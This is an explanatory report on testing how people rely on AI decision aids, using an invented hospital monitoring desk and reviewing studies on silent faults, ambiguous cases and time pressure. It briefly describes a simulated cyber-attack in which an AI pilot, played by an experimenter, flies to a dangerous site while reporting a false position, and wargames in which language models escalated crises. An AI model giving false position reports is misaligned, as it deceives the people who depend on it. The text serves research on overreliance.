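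Ten puzzles are too few to establish how far people eventually recover. They also give little basis for judging individuals, since a player's score over five puzzles can only be a multiple of 20%. D is especially sensitive to chance because it depends on the single worst block. Dividing the same data into smaller blocks will usually produce a lower minimum, so the block size also needs to be set beforehand.

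The change in the chess experiment was also unusually abrupt, from 80% to 20% between one puzzle and the next, and players learned after every move whether it had worked. A hospital's model is more likely to decline over months, and a nurse may not learn a patient's outcome for hours, if at all. Her decisions would probably suffer less at any moment, but she would take much longer to notice the decline. A hospital can test this by lowering the model's accuracy in small steps and telling nurses each outcome only when they would learn it at work.

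*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a more recent air traffic control experiment. Each session has eight minutes with advanced automation, eight with the tools that controllers normally use, and eight with advanced automation that malfunctions. Testers can therefore compare performance during the malfunctions with performance using the normal tools, which have little automation, as well as with performance when the advanced automation works. But the malfunctions always come last, when the participants are more practised and more tired, so a hospital copying the design should vary the order.

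### Faults that one person cannot fix

A chess player has all the information she needs to correct a bad suggestion, but people in many workplaces have to get some of it from somebody else. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments on this problem. In each, a navigator, a pilot and a photographer flew a simulated aircraft to photograph targets and communicated by text message.

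In the third experiment, 20 teams flew ten missions of 40 minutes each. The navigator and photographer were participants, while a trained experimenter in another room played an AI pilot with a limited vocabulary. Because a person controlled the "AI", the team could introduce exactly the faults they wanted:

- **Automation failures** removed information from the pilot's or the photographer's display for a set period. A colleague still had it and could pass it on.
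- **Autonomy failures** made the AI pilot misunderstand a message or fail to anticipate what the team needed.
- **A simulated cyber-attack** made the AI pilot fly to a dangerous site while claiming to be somewhere else.

Teams had a limited time to overcome each fault. Over the missions, they overcame more of the automation failures and fewer of the autonomy failures, and they coped worst with the attack. This fits the distinction between announced and silent faults, because a user can see what is missing from a blank display, while a false position report looks like any other message. In one team that failed, the photographer may not have known that an attack was under way. A team that overcame every fault exchanged more messages during each of them than other teams did.

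However, the attack happened only once, near the end of the last and busiest mission, so workload and fatigue may explain part of the poor result. Teams also overcame fewer of the later autonomy failures, but this proves they got worse at handling them only if those failures were no harder than the earlier ones. A hospital that wants to compare faults should spread them evenly over busy and quiet periods.

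In the second experiment, teams with working AI software as the pilot overcame unexpected problems about as well as teams with an ordinary participant as the pilot. Both did worse than teams whose pilot was an experimenter who followed a script and asked the others for information at the right moments. If those requests explain the difference, a hospital could get a similar benefit by giving the nurse a short list of questions to ask the ward when a reading looks wrong.

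Measuring how quickly such teams change their behaviour after a fault is a poor substitute for checking whether they got the information they needed. Grimm (2020), in *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, measured this speed in two experiments with the same kind of aircraft task. Teams that reached the peak of their reorganisation sooner processed targets more efficiently, but scored lower on a direct measure of performance during and after the failure.

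### Testing the fallback

The fallback at the invented desk is for wards to take readings by hand and phone them in. The hospital should first test it with an announced fault, where the tester tells the nurse that the oxygen data are unavailable and asks her to start the fallback. If she can't make it work even with this help, testing with a silent failure would only reveal the same problem less clearly. On the night shift, this first trial would reveal that nobody has a list of the wards' phone numbers.

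The tester then repeats the trial without a warning. In this invented run, the recording is of a patient whose oxygen level fell from 96% to 88% over 25 minutes:

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The oxygen reading freezes at 96%, while the pulse and blood pressure stay live |
| 9 | The patient's rising pulse opens a case, with a low risk score |
| 12 | The nurse checks the time of the oxygen reading and stops using it |
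| 19 | She finds the ward's number |
| 23 | The ward reports a true oxygen level of 89% |
| 24 | The ward calls the duty doctor |

Detection takes 12 minutes, so the desk misses mark (d) by two minutes. Takeover takes another 11 minutes, seven of which are spent finding a phone number. A printed list of numbers would remove most of that delay at almost no cost.

The run also exposes a weakness in the software, which opens a case when a patient's readings change. A frozen reading never changes, and here the nurse noticed the patient because the pulse happened to rise. The tester should therefore include a recording in which only the oxygen level changes, so that no case opens and nothing prompts the nurse. If the desk fails that trial, the remedy is an automatic warning when readings become too old, or regular checks by the ward.

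To make the test realistic, somebody has to play the ward staff and give the true values from the recording when the nurse calls. In some trials, nobody should answer. The false-alarm trials for mark (d) should include patients whose oxygen levels are naturally steady.

A fallback that works for one patient can be useless when every patient needs it at once. If the oxygen data froze across the hospital and each call took four minutes, one nurse would need nearly 27 hours to check 400 patients. Even if each ward could report ten patients in a six-minute call, checking everyone once would take four hours. So in a complete failure, the wards would have to recognise emergencies themselves and call the doctor directly. This is a different fallback with different people in charge, so it needs its own test.

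None of the four pass marks covers the fallback's performance, so the hospital should add one that does before testing. The natural reference is the 80% of emergencies that unaided nurses recognise with good data. Nurses working by phone will probably recognise fewer, and the hospital has to decide how many fewer it can accept, and for how long.

Testers should also check how the fallback ends, and they can reuse the earlier test case in which one value refreshes while the feed is still frozen. A simple rule would be to compare several new readings with manual measurements before trusting the screen again. The nurse should also review patients whose condition changed during the failure, because the model may have no record of those hours.

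The hospital should repeat these tests at intervals, because people lose skills they don't use. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) points to aviation, where regulators expect pilots to keep practising manual flight and checking that automated results are reasonable. It argues that surgeons should maintain and periodically demonstrate their ability to work without AI. This is an argument by analogy, and no trial at the hospital desk or in a similar setting supports it, but repeating the announced test takes little effort. If nurses recognised 80% of emergencies without the score last year and recognise 70% this year on cases of equal difficulty, they have become a weaker fallback, even if their everyday results with the score have not changed.

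## Testing on ambiguous cases

Even when the readings are accurate and the model works, neither the nurse nor the model can be sure about some patients. Researchers have tested such cases less than one might expect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) observes that much of the literature uses tasks with a verifiable answer, where people accept or reject one recommendation. RAIR, RSR and the pass marks also depend on knowing the correct answer, so ambiguous cases need other scoring methods.

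### Three kinds of ambiguity

A case can be ambiguous because the evidence fits several explanations, because the outcome is not yet settled, or because the rule or goal does not say what to do. At the invented desk, these might look as follows:

| | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unclear evidence** | A fast pulse could come from pain, fever or internal bleeding | More information |
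| **Unsettled outcome** | A stable patient may or may not deteriorate overnight | Time |
| **Unclear rule** | The nurse must call the doctor for every high score, but must not interrupt a resuscitation, and a high score appears during one | Someone with the authority to decide |

The last column describes a good response. Phoning the ward for more detail makes sense when the pulse is fast, but the nurse cannot learn from any further reading which of two instructions takes priority.

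Real cases often combine several kinds of ambiguity. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) describes predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, where the outcome is months or years away and doctors get no immediate feedback on whether to trust the AI. Data are often missing, and specialists still debate some of the diagnostic categories. A tester should start with one kind of ambiguity at a time, because otherwise they can't tell what caused a poor result.

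### Building the cases

The simplest source of cases with unclear evidence is past patients on whom experts disagree. The tester asks ten experienced clinicians to judge each patient separately, without seeing the score, and keeps the cases that divide them six to four or five to five. Some splits arise only because the clinicians understood the question differently, and asking each for a one-line reason helps to find these.

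Testers can also make a case ambiguous by withholding information. The tester takes a patient record that makes the problem obvious and removes one item, such as a blood test. Half of the nurses see the full record and half see the reduced one, so any difference between the groups comes from the missing item. Nurses who ask for the item should be given it, because whether they ask is part of the result. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, used a similar idea in crisis games in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the games as a randomised trial in which players with at least ten years' experience in national security knew different amounts about how far a rival power had adopted AI.

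The tester can also use conflicting cues, such as falling blood pressure and a note from the ward that the patient looks well. Both cues must be true, because a false one would test whether the nurse can spot a fault, as in the previous section.

The tester pauses a recording a few hours before the patient recovered or deteriorated, while the outcome was still uncertain, and asks the nurse what will happen. The test needs to include patients who looked alike at that moment but later fared differently, with recoveries and deteriorations in about the same proportions as on the wards. If every patient in the test deteriorated, nurses would soon learn to predict deterioration every time.

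To test unclear rules, the tester looks through the procedure for instructions that can conflict and sets up a case where they do. It is worth first asking each of the hospital's managers separately what they would want the nurse to do. If they all agree, the hospital should rewrite the rule. If they disagree, the test will show how nurses handle a question their managers have not settled.

Every set also needs some clear cases, or a nurse who escalates everything will look perfect.

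### Comparing people with a spread of experts

If six of ten clinicians would call a doctor for a patient, either decision is defensible, and the tester can't mark a single nurse right or wrong. The tester can still compare groups. In this invented result, everyone judges the same patient with the same readings:

| | Would call a doctor |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without the score | 60% |
| Nurses without the score | 55% |
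| Nurses shown a high score | 95% |
| Nurses shown a low score | 10% |

Without the model's score, the nurses are divided in much the same way as the clinicians. When they see the score, nearly all of them follow it, whether it is high or low. Some change in their judgments is reasonable, because the score adds evidence when the readings are ambiguous. How much they should change depends on how often the model has been right about similar patients, which can't be inferred from its accuracy on clear cases. If the model does no better than chance on ambiguous patients, its score should not affect the nurses' judgments.

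Matching the experts doesn't prove that an answer is right, since ten clinicians who learned from the same guideline may share the same mistake. A panel of ten is also too small to measure opinion precisely. A six-to-four split in favor of calling is compatible with anywhere from about 26% to 88% of all such clinicians wanting to call, so the tester needs a larger panel before giving much weight to a gap of 10 or 20 points.

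### Scoring forecasts against what happened later

When the outcome will eventually be known, the tester can ask for a probability and wait. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here a nurse forecasts which of four patients will need emergency treatment within 12 hours:

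| Patient | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared difference | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Her Brier score is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) ÷ 4 = 0.125. If she forecasts both before and after seeing the model's score, the change in her Brier score shows whether the advice helped.

Under this formula, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. A nurse who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100%. A good forecast can still score badly on a single patient, so scores need to be averaged over many patients.

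The Brier score can make people look more skilled than they are when emergencies are rare. If one case in ten is an emergency, a nurse who says 10% for every patient scores 0.09, close to the perfect score of 0, without distinguishing any patient from another. The tester should therefore compare each nurse's score with the score for that constant forecast. The formula also penalises an error in the safe direction as heavily as an equal error in the dangerous one, and it doesn't measure what the nurse does for the patient after making her estimate.

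Treatment can also distort the score. If the nurse predicts a 70% chance of an emergency and calls the doctor, who prevents it, a careless tester would record an outcome of 0 and penalise her for a good prediction. The definition of the outcome should therefore include emergencies that staff prevented, although someone then has to judge which patients would have deteriorated without treatment. The Brier score doesn't work for unclear rules, because no later event will show which instruction should have taken priority.

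### Recording what people do about their doubt

A third approach is to score whether people sought information, deferred the decision or escalated it when they should have. The tester has to define in advance when each response is right, which usually follows from how the case was built. If a missing blood test would resolve the ambiguity and there is time to get it, the nurse should ask for it. If the answer will only become clear later, she should set a time to reassess, and then do so. If two instructions conflict, she should pass the question to someone who can decide.

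Results on ambiguous cases mean little without the clear cases for comparison. If nurses phone the ward for 70% of patients when an item is missing and for 15% of the same patients when it is shown, they are responding to the gap. If the rates are 70% and 65%, they are phoning out of habit, and the calls take up time that other patients need.

Deferring can be the right decision even in an emergency. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an AI's speed may be a weakness in international crises, because leaders sometimes need to slow events down. A tester who treated every delay as a failure would penalise some correct decisions.

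These records cover the steps leading to a decision but not the decision itself. A nurse may ask an excellent question and ignore the answer, or ask only because she knows someone is watching. So the tester should combine these records with the expert spread or the Brier score, whichever suits the case.

### The trip-planning experiment

*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) reports one of the few experiments to vary uncertainty directly. The researchers asked 258 online participants to choose the route that minimized travel time and cost. Each participant planned three trips, each as a three-step trial, and the AI was right on two of them.

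The task had six versions, each with different participants. The versions combined three levels of complexity (4, 8 or 12 features of the trip to consider, such as traffic and weather) with two kinds of uncertainty. In "diagnostic" tasks, the trip was about to start and participants had exact values. In "prognostic" tasks, the trip was two weeks away and they had ranges, estimates and probabilities.

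| | 4 features | 8 features | 12 features | Diagnostic | Prognostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final choice correct | 79% | 58% | 61% | 72% | 60% |
| Switch fraction | 18% | 26% | 34% | 22% | 31% |
| RAIR | 22% | 33% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| RSR | 64% | 34% | 38% | 50% | 40% |

People switched to the AI's answer more often when the task was complex or uncertain, and their final choices were worse. On tasks with 4 features, they did better than the AI, which was 67% accurate. With 8 or 12 features, they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. The difference in RSR between diagnostic and prognostic tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Salimzadeh and colleagues also measured trust with a questionnaire and found no detectable change with complexity or uncertainty.

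The two factors also interacted. In prognostic tasks, participants were more accurate with 12 features than with 8, and their accuracy approached the AI's. Salimzadeh and colleagues interpret this as more appropriate reliance. It is also possible that participants gave up on the harder problems and copied the AI, which would bring them close to its accuracy even if they couldn't tell good advice from bad.

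People don't always defer to a machine when they are uncertain. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They tended to reject its advice, especially when an attack threatened high collateral damage. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 236 cadets at the US Military Academy had better calibrated trust in such systems than comparable members of the public. A hospital can't assume whether its nurses will accept or reject a machine's advice, so it has to test them on its own ambiguous cases.

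The trip-planning study covers only some ambiguous cases. The experimenters had a correct route for every trip, including the future ones, so participants never faced conflicting goals or a question without an answer. Salimzadeh and colleagues also did not test missing data or conflicting information, which they name as other forms of uncertainty.

### What the first answers change

On trips where the AI was wrong, Liu found that complexity was strongly associated with final accuracy (χ² = 14.02, p < .001). The association was much weaker after adjusting for B−, the share of people who were right before seeing the advice (χ² = 4.26, p = .119). As noted earlier, accuracy on these trips fell only slightly after the advice, so most people who ended up with a wrong route had already chosen one before seeing the AI's suggestion. The pattern in the table above may therefore not mean that complexity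 makes people more vulnerable to wrong advice.

The RSR figures may reflect the same problem. Each participant saw only one wrong suggestion, and RSR should leave out anyone whose first answer on that trip was wrong. The average RSR is about 45%, almost the same as the share of final answers that were right on those trips (45.7%). One would expect this match if the calculation had counted those people as zeros. If so, the fall from 64% to 34% shows mainly that fewer people started with the right route.

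Testers should record unaided performance on the same ambiguous cases. Suppose nurses at the desk recognise 88% of clear emergencies and 62% of ambiguous ones unaided, and 85% and 60% when they see a wrong score. The wrong score lowers recognition by three points on clear cases and two on ambiguous ones, and both results meet mark (b). Without the unaided figures, the 25-point gap between 85% and 60% would look like a serious weakness in how the nurses handle advice. The ambiguous patients are still at greater risk, but changing how the screen presents the score would help them little. They need better information or a faster route to a doctor.

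The p-value of .119 is too high to claim that complexity affects how people respond to wrong advice, but it doesn't rule out an effect. If there were no effect, chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 12% of the time. With only 43 people in each version and one wrong suggestion per person, the share of correct final answers in a version is also uncertain by up to 15 percentage points in either direction.

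To show that an effect is negligible, the tester has to decide beforehand what size would matter and then collect enough data to rule out an effect that large. At the desk, that size might be the five points in mark (b). A non-significant result alone does not show that an effect is negligible, since a small enough test will nearly always produce one.

### A crisis with no best answer

Wargames suit tests with unclear rules and goals because their designers can deliberately leave out a correct answer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes such a wargame, played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the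 ships, and avoid escalation. An action that protects service members can easily escalate the crisis.

The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The experimenters randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The teams then responded to China, which the experimenters had randomly assigned either to escalate or to try to preserve the status quo.

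Lamparth and colleagues had three language models play the same game separately, with one model writing the discussion for a whole team of six. They used the experts' choices as the standard and checked whether each model chose each action about as often as the human teams did. GPT-3.5 matched the teams on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the difference was not statistically significant, so some matches may only reflect the small number of human teams.

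The models also handled the competing priorities differently. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's list, even though the list included avoiding escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they chose some of the options for holding fire less often. Telling the models that all the players were pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their choices. The models' simulated players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony".

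Human and AI decisions can also be compared for consistency, which does not require a correct answer. Human teams acted aggressively in the second move 94% of the time if they had done so in the first, and 65% of the time if they had first tried to calm the situation. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100% and 86%, so an early attempt to calm the situation was a weaker predictor of later restraint.

Because the experimenters assigned the conditions at random, the game can show how a change in the situation affects choices. China's posture changed what the experts did, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. The game also shows the range of actions that experts consider acceptable. It can't show that the experts chose better than the models, since there was no best action, or that real leaders would act as the players did in a game with nothing at stake. *Where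 Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) adds that the cause of escalation by AI players is still unknown.

All three models are now old, but the choice of model probably still matters. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports systematic differences between Claude, GPT and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises.

The experiment's largest gap as a stress test is that the experts and the models played separately. No expert received a model's advice, so the experiment did not test overreliance or who prevails in a disagreement. A hospital adapting the design would show the score to some nurses but not others, give both groups the same conflicting instructions, and compare their decisions with the range of senior clinicians' answers.

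## Testing under time pressure

Most good responses to an ambiguous case take time. If phoning the ward takes four minutes and the nurse has three, she has to decide from what is on the screen, where the model's score is the quickest thing to read. A test under time pressure measures what she does with that score and whether she reaches a decision at all.

### Three ways to take time away

- **A deadline per case** gives the nurse a fixed limit, such as three minutes, for each patient.
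- **A fast stream of cases** gives her 12 patients and 36 minutes, and she decides how to divide the time.
- **Late advice** leaves her total time unchanged but delivers the score near the end of it.

A deadline and a stream can allow the same average time per patient but produce different results. In a stream, the nurse can spend a minute on each easy patient and save time for the hard ones. She can also get stuck on the second patient and never reach the twelfth. The tester should therefore record the order in which she takes the cases and how long she spends on each.

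To test late advice at the invented desk, the tester could set a five-minute limit and show each group of nurses the score at a different time: immediately, after two minutes, after four minutes, or never. Only the score is delayed. The patient's readings stay current, unlike those in the section on degraded sensors. The most useful comparison is between the four-minute group and the group that never sees a score. If the four-minute group takes longer to decide and is no more accurate, the nurses are probably waiting for a score that doesn't help them, and the hospital should consider hiding scores that arrive that late.

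### Setting the limits

A time limit picked at random can easily be too loose to matter or too tight for anyone to meet. Before setting limits, the tester should time nurses on recorded cases, with no limit and no score. Suppose they finish a quarter of the cases within three minutes, half within four, three quarters within six and 90% within ten. The tester then uses those four times as limits and adds a tighter one of two minutes. If the average is five minutes, it would be a poor guide on its own, because a few long cases raise it.

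The tester also needs to know how often nurses face each limit at work. At the desk, the rule allows 30 minutes after a case opens, so a nurse has only three minutes if the case has already waited 27. The tester can use the software's logs to check how often that happens and weight the three-minute results accordingly.

When time runs out, the software should close the case. If the nurse can still answer after that, she isn't working to a real deadline, and the test won't show how many patients would have gone without a decision.

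### Plotting accuracy against time

An unanswered case counts as a failure. If nurses leave 20% of emergencies unanswered and get 85% of the rest right, they have recognised 68% of all emergencies (0.80 × 0.85).

Leaving out unanswered cases can reverse a comparison. Suppose that with the score, nurses answer 98% of emergencies within three minutes and get 83% of those right, so they recognise 81% of all emergencies, compared with 68% without it. If only answered cases count, they seem to do slightly worse with the score (83%) than without it (85%). Stable patients need a separate count, because a nurse who never reaches a stable patient makes no needless call but hasn't judged the patient correctly either.

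The tester then plots the results with the time allowed on the horizontal axis and draws separate lines for right and wrong scores. These invented figures show the share of emergencies that nurses recognise:

| Time allowed | 10 min | 6 min | 4 min | 3 min | 2 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 80% | 80% | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Score is right | 93% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 72% |
| Score is wrong | 65% | 62% | 50% | 30% | 15% |

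If the model is right about 95% of emergencies, nurses with the score recognise 91.6% of them when they have ten minutes and 81.3% when they have three. Their advantage over nurses without the score grows from about 12 points to 13, so on average the score looks slightly more valuable under pressure. But the harm from a wrong score also grows, from 15 points to 38, and both figures exceed the five points allowed under mark (b).

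When the time is cut from ten minutes to three, nurses with a wrong score (bottom row) lose 35 points, but unaided nurses (top row) also lose 12. Roughly a third of the 35-point fall therefore comes from having less time to do the job, and the rest from the wrong score having a greater effect on people in a hurry.

### Logic puzzles with a timer

The clearest evidence that deadlines change how people use advice comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), in which online participants played a game of prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and a set of rules for treating it. The best medicine scored 1, a correct medicine that addressed fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and each of the other two kinds 20%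 of the time, so its average score was 0.70.

Some participants worked without the AI. A second group saw its recommendation and a short explanation along with the puzzle, and a third saw them only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mixture. In the timed version, one clock counted down the shift and another showed the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. This was tight, since participants without timers averaged 76 to 86 seconds. The experiment therefore combined a deadline per case with a fast stream of cases and can't separate their effects.

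In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers or without:

| | Average score, untimed → timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed → timed | Overreliance, untimed → timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI shown first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Person answers first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that participants gave as their own answer. The timers raised it significantly when the AI came first (p = .008). Yet that group's average score hardly changed, partly because many of the faulty recommendations they copied still earned half a point. Copying the AI also gave them the right answer most of the time, while people without it did much worse. The AI's help raised scores by 11 points without timers and 23 with them.

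The better order depends on what the tester wants to protect. At these average speeds, someone who sees the AI first gets through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points, while someone who answers first gets through 22 and scores about 17. If total output matters most, the AI should come first. A hospital that has to meet mark (b) would have reason to prefer the slower order.

An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off every five minutes and found no significant rise in overreliance (p = .13). Participants kept up their fast pace after a timer was removed, so the untimed blocks no longer showed how people work without time pressure. A hospital should therefore assign different nurses to different time limits.

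Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who copied the AI's mistakes early tended to keep doing so. On hard puzzles with timers, the half of participants who copied most were 70% accurate when they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and 55% when they saw it first. The other half gained little from answering first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a hospital might require only the staff who benefit from answering first to do so.

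### Spam reviews and money

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared the effects of a deadline and the risk of losing money. They recruited 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, in three-step trials like those in the section on disagreement. Each person judged 24 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. For eight reviews, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. For another eight, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and for the remaining eight, the bonus required a correct answer within 30 seconds.

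The threat of losing money made people slower. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, with little effect on accuracy. The deadline made people rush more than necessary. They averaged 30 seconds per review without a limit, so most could have met the deadline by hurrying slightly, but they cut their average to 20 seconds.

The time limit lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount. RSR (how often people kept a correct answer after wrong advice) also fell, and RAIR (how often they accepted a correction) fell among participants who had explanations. But time pressure did not significantly predict either ratio in the regressions. Each person saw only four wrong recommendations per condition, and people get only about 55% of these reviews right unaided, so each person's RSR in a condition was based on about two reviews.

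Haduong and Smith attribute the decline partly to heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant reported "relying on the AI's decision" in the timed cases. Heavier reliance can't be the whole explanation, because people who only followed the AI more often would have a lower RSR but a higher RAIR. If both ratios fell, rushing made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

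For professionals, the most relevant test is in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others.

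Without the AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3. With the AI, the error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, which was not significant. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimate when the countdown was running. On a scale from 0 (kept their own estimate) to 1 (adopted the AI's), the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a small but significant change.

To count overturned judgements, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong along with the AI. Exactly half of these came under the countdown, so it did not make them more common. In 29 other cases, the AI led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. Together, these changes left nine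 fewer correct answers, even though the AI reduced the average error. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it does not measure how often experts gave way to wrong advice.

The overturned estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. This is weak evidence, since there were only 19 cases in each condition, the errors varied widely, and the comparison is purely descriptive. Experts' estimates of tumour cells also vary considerably, so some would have crossed the 25% line on a second look two weeks later even without advice. A group that repeated the task unaided was needed to measure how many.

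A later analysis of the same data, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treats each final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

If a nurse puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 40%, the nurse has moved halfway to the score, so w is 0.5. Experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and its influence grew under the countdown. Those with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Because w can capture a shift that crosses no threshold, it would suit a desk where nurses give percentages. The tester should calculate w separately for right and wrong scores, since a high w is desirable when the score is right.

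### Why the effects are mixed

These studies probably disagree partly because their designs differ. The largest rise in overreliance appeared when each person worked only with timers or only without them. The spam-review and pathology studies put everyone through both conditions. If people carried hurried habits into the untimed work, as they did in the alien game, the measured differences would be smaller than the true ones.

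The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues that separately reduced the time people had to give a first answer and the time they had to revise it. Less time for the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI. Less time to revise usually made them rely on it less, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than reconsidering it. In an AI-first workflow, the quick option is to copy the recommendation. A deadline may therefore lead people to choose whichever answer takes the least effort, which would explain why it can increase overreliance in one arrangement and underreliance in another. No single study has tested this explanation across all the arrangements, so the tester should use the same order of steps that nurses follow at work.

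None of these experiments closely reproduces the pressure that professionals face. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than a countdown on each one. The recent evidence on emergency medical crews comes from interviews, which are even further from a timed test. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency clinicians, who worried that AI could disrupt the shared awareness crews need to coordinate. The interviews can't show how a crew would perform with the AI, but they suggest what to measure. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which stressed paramedics still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication and their recall of the case got worse. A crew could make the right decision in time and still fail to tell the hospital, so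 the test should continue until the handover. The separate effects of stress belong with the combined tests later on.

### The Air Force's DASH and MASH exercises

The US Air Force has run the best-known recent comparisons of people and AI under time pressure. In its DASH exercises (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), companies have about two weeks to build planning tools, which military staff then try in simulated battles.

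In the second exercise of 2025, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference in speed. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The Department of War said the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

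The third exercise, in September 2025, produced the figures that people usually quote. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, people took around 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48% were viable and tactically valid. AI tools were "up to 90% faster", and the best of them reached 97%. (Taken literally, 90% off 19 minutes leaves nearly two minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who led the exercise, also said that the tools took less than one.)

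Ohlund described how the comparison worked in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Several features favoured the machines:

- **Training.** Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved other domains, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
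- **Briefing.** People and tools received the same 20 or so pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People often forgot or misremembered this material under pressure. The company behind the 97% result had cleaned up all the data and converted the text for its tool beforehand.
- **Time.** The organisers gave participants an hour and deliberately put them under stress. Without results from crews who had more time, nobody can tell how much of the 52% failure rate came from the deadline and how much from unfamiliar work.
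- **Selection.** The 97% belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48% describes people in general. The fair comparisons would be average with average, or best with best.

The meaning of "viable" is also unclear. Neither the Air Force's release nor Ohlund's interview gives the criteria, identifies the judges, or indicates whether they knew which plans came from the software. Judges who knew could have rated those plans more harshly or more leniently. A plan judged viable may also still fail in a simulated battle.

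The result is good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people can. It doesn't show how quickly people and software can reach a sound decision together, as the Air Force intends. If a tool drafts a plan in 1 minute and an officer needs 10 minutes to check it, the decision takes 11 minutes. An officer who struggles to write a viable plan from unfamiliar material may also struggle to spot a bad one. One participant described some of the tools' output as "80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point, but the published results include no time or viability figure for crews working with the tools.

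The organisers watched for hallucinations (output the AI had made up) and reported none. That checks the software but doesn't show whether crews would catch an error. The published accounts describe no trial with deliberately wrong plans or degraded data. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. The exercise may therefore have done little to test the weakness that Claude described after the previous one.

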